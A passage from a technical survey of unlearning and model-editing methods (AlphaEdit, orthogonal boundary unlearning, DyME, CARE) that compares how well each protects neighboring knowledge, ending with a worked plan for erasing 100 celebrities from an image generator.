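Protecting neighbors hardly changed the average forgetting score, but it apparently made the removed facts somewhat easier to extract. On adversarial questions, which are designed to trick the model into revealing the target, the scores rose from 26.8 to 32.5 and from 31.5 to 34.0 (lower is better).

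### Allowing only harmless directions

Rehearsal makes damage to neighboring concepts less likely but doesn't rule it out. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) try to rule it out for edits like MEMIT's by allowing only changes that have no effect on protected facts.

Put the protected keys side by side in a matrix $K_0$. A change $\Delta$ to the weight matrix $W$ leaves all their values alone if $\Delta K_0=0$. To find such changes, take every eigenvector $u$ of $K_0K_0^T$ whose eigenvalue is zero. Then

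$$\|K_0^Tu\|^2=u^TK_0K_0^Tu=0$$

so $u$ is at a right angle to every protected key. Collect these vectors, each of length 1 and at right angles to one another, in a matrix $\hat U$ and let $P=\hat U\hat U^T$. This projection keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the free directions, known as the null space. Since $PK_0=0$, any change of the form $\Delta P$ gives

$$(W+\Delta P)K_0=WK_0$$

AlphaEdit then looks for the best edit of this form. With $K_1$ for the new keys, $R$ for the gaps between the new values and the layer's current outputs, and $K_p$ for the keys of earlier edits, it minimizes

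$$\|\Delta PK_1-R\|^2+\|\Delta P\|^2+\|\Delta PK_p\|^2$$

The three terms fit the new facts, keep the change small and protect the earlier edits. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Delta P=RK_1^TP\,\big(K_pK_p^TP+K_1K_1^TP+I\big)^{-1}$$

In the Paris landmarks example, the weights are (5, 0), the Eiffel Tower's key is (0.6, 0.8) and the Louvre's is (1, 0). Protecting the Louvre means the edit can change only the second weight. If we ignore the two penalty terms, lowering the Eiffel Tower's score from 3 to −2 means reducing that weight by 6.25, because 0.8 × 6.25 = 5. The Louvre's score stays at 5, whereas the unprotected edit lowered it to 2. But the score of the Orsay Museum, whose key (0.8, 0.6) is unprotected, falls from 4 to 0.25. If the developer protects the Orsay as well, the two protected keys span the whole plane, so $P$ becomes zero and no edit is possible.

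Fang and colleagues protect 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia, but a layer has only thousands of dimensions, so protecting them all exactly would probably leave no room for edits. They make room by treating directions with eigenvalues below 0.01 as free. The guarantee is therefore approximate, and it is weakest for a neighbor whose key lies in a rarely used direction.

The table shows the share of CounterFact neighborhood prompts that each model passed before and after 2,000 edits, made in batches of 100.

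| Model | Before | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 89.5% | 51.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-J | 83.1% | 63.6% | 75.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 78.5% | 60.5% | 66.4% |

AlphaEdit did better than MEMIT on all three models, but Llama still lost over 21 points. On zsRE, where the check uses unrelated facts, Llama's score rose from 31.9% to 32.6%. A random sample of Wikipedia evidently protects general knowledge much better than it protects the neighbors of particular edits.

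Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced these scores and then continued to 10,000 edits. At 5,000, only about half the edits worked in any of the four models they tested, but by 10,000 the success rate had climbed back to 97.8% in GPT-J and 69.4% in Llama 3 8B. They suggest that the free directions had filled up by 5,000 edits, which doesn't fit the recovery, because filled directions should not become free again. They leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real or an artifact of the evaluation.

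AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, whose layers have a different structure. Edited models that scored well still wrote incoherent text, though a fault in the published code may be the cause. A developer should read some of the output before trusting the scores.

### Protecting matched harmless questions

The projection protects only what the sample of kept knowledge represents. Ronchetti therefore builds the projection from harmless questions matched to hazardous ones. For example, a question about verifying a security patch is matched to one about exploiting the flaw the patch fixes. The method, orthogonal boundary unlearning, protects the directions that carry most of the model's activity on the harmless questions, usually 95%. It then trains the model on hazardous text with capped gradient ascent, using only the remaining directions.

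The protected share of the dimensions grew more slowly than the number of questions, because questions about one field share many directions. Ten questions took up 4.0% of the dimensions on average, 100 took up 16.0% and 500 took up 26.6%. With a stricter threshold of 99%, 500 questions took up 59%.

The results for removal are less encouraging. Qwen3.5-4B went from answering 22.5% of hazardous requests to answering 3.9%, and it answered every harmless one both before and after. But this test doesn't check whether the answers are correct. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous cybersecurity fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%, so most of the knowledge remained. In Granite-4.2-3B that accuracy fell from 38.4% to 28.1%, but the MMLU score also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%. Ronchetti found that MMLU scores fell in every setting where hazardous knowledge dropped substantially.

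### An eraser for each prompt

*DYME* (Liu, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) trains a small adapter for each target and switches on only the adapters for the targets that a prompt involves, instead of applying one set of changes to every prompt. During training, a penalty pushes the adapters' effects closer to orthogonal, so that they interfere less when several are on.

The main score is the harmonic mean of the share of targets removed and the share of kept concepts drawn correctly. With one target per prompt, DyME averaged 90.8%, and its score stayed essentially the same regardless of the length of the removal list. ESD and two other methods that change the model permanently fell to about 30% when the list reached 20 concepts.

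DyME's scores for kept concepts are identical to the original model's, as expected if no adapter is on. Its protection of neighbors therefore depends entirely on choosing the right adapters. In Liu and colleagues' workflow, the user specifies the targets, so these scores don't measure how well an automatic selector would work. A selector that matches names would miss prompts that describe a target without naming it, and one based on similar meanings could mistake neighbors for targets, as HyperErase might.

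Prompts with many targets are also difficult. The score fell from 82.0% with two targets to 40.1% with five, although even the original model drew all five concepts only about a quarter of the time. For the largest brands, which include up to 62 characters, at least one forbidden character still appeared in 51% of pictures.

Like HyperErase, DyME keeps the safeguard separate from the generator's weights, so it suits a company that runs the generator on its own servers but not one that publishes the weights.

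### When protection weakens the removal

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, show how protecting neighbors can interfere with removing a target. They start from AdaVD, a method that works during image generation. It takes each word's value vector and subtracts the part that points along the target's vector $t$. Their own method, CARE, subtracts along a different direction:

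$$d=\Big(\tfrac{1}{M}B^TB+\gamma I\Big)^{-1}t$$

The rows of $B$ are the vectors of $M$ kept concepts, and a smaller $\gamma$ protects them more strongly.

Suppose "person", at (1, 0), is the only protected concept, Clinton is at (0.6, 0.8), Murray is at (0.8, 0.6) and $\gamma$ is 0.5. Then $d$ is (0.4, 1.6). AdaVD at full strength moves "person" by 0.60 and Murray by 0.96, and removes Clinton's vector completely. CARE moves "person" by only 0.24 and Murray by 0.78, but it leaves Clinton's vector at 39% of its original length.

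Upman and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together. CARE changed the pictures of SpongeBob less than AdaVD did (an FID of 7.47 against 9.34), and it also changed the other three kept concepts less. But Mickey's CLIP score, where lower means better erased, fell from 26.57 to 22.55 with CARE and to 19.93 with AdaVD, so CARE achieved only about 60% of AdaVD's reduction. Snoopy was an exception, as CARE erased it slightly better than AdaVD did (19.45 against 20.29).

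A small change in $\gamma$ can shift the balance sharply. In a smaller test on Bruce Lee, $\gamma=0.2$ lowered his CLIP score to 17.2, while $\gamma=0.1$ left it at 30.0, almost the same as in the original model.

Results were worse when the protected concepts were closely related to Bruce Lee. His score was 22.9 instead of 17.2, and pictures of Tom Cruise changed more. This seems to contradict the advice to rehearse the closest concepts, but the two methods may work differently. The vectors of several close neighbors together may contain most of the target's own vector, so a constraint that protects them would also protect the target. Rehearsal requires only that the neighbors' pictures stay right, which may be possible while still removing the target. This is tentative because the test covered one target and one kept celebrity. For now, it seems sensible to rehearse close neighbors and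 reserve hard constraints for broader concepts such as "person".

### A worked decision for 100 celebrities

Suppose a company must remove 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion, wants to keep 100 others, and plans to publish the model. Publication rules out DyME and CARE, because both leave the generator's own weights unchanged.

The company first groups the targets. It uses George and colleagues' distance measure to compare all 4,950 pairs of names, then clusters the names by distance. This might give a dozen groups, such as politicians, action stars and several people named Bill. Each group gets one adapter that protects the category "person", as in Tu and colleagues' method.

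Next, the company estimates overlap by using the original generator to calculate what share of each kept person's activations lies close to those of any target. Suppose the share is above half for 40 people. Because this measure is untested, the company uses it only to decide whom to monitor. It puts 20 of the 40, chosen at random, in the rehearsal data and keeps the other 20 for testing.

The evidence favors joint removal over sequential removal. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit left GPT-J's neighborhood score at 62.2% after 10,000 edits made in batches. That is more than 11 points below the score after MEMIT made as many edits in one operation, even though AlphaEdit has extra protection. MACE left most kept celebrities recognizable after removing 100 others jointly, but only 3% of related concepts survived when it made ten removals in sequence. The two MACE tests used different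 concepts and scores, but the difference is very large. The company should therefore remove all 100 jointly, and restart from the original model if more requests arrive.

Rehearsal uses the 20 chosen neighbors, prompts such as "person" and "businessman", and some random captions to preserve general quality. George and colleagues needed three chip-hours per target. At that rate, the whole list would take about 300 chip-hours, a tiny fraction of the compute needed for retraining.

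Before the full run, the company removes 10, 20 and then 40 targets, each time from a fresh copy of the model. A pilot with only ten targets would not be enough, because the model may lose neighboring concepts faster as the list grows, as happened in Tu and colleagues' experiment.

The procedure also sets a stopping rule before training starts. Every 100 steps, it merges the adapters and tests the result. Training stops at the first version that produces recognizable targets in at most 5% of pictures, from both direct and indirect prompts. That version is accepted only if the 20 test neighbors keep at least 85% of their original accuracy and none has lost more than 25 points. The 25-point limit can't be much stricter, because with 50 pictures per person before and after, chance alone can produce a difference of about 16 points.

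| Steps (invented results) | Targets recognized | Test neighbors preserved | Largest single loss | Controls preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38% | 97% | 8 points | 99% |
| 200 | 11% | 93% | 14 points | 99% |
| 300 | 4% | 88% | 22 points | 98% |
| 400 | 1% | 76% | 41 points | 97% |

Here the company stops at 300 steps and accepts the result. Another 100 steps would have lowered the target score by three more points and the neighbor score by twelve. If the version at 300 steps had failed the neighbor test, further training on the same objective would probably have increased the damage. The company could then have tried rehearsing more neighbors. If that also failed, it would have had to leave the group with the most overlap off the removal list, or keep the model on its own servers and use an eraser such as DyME.
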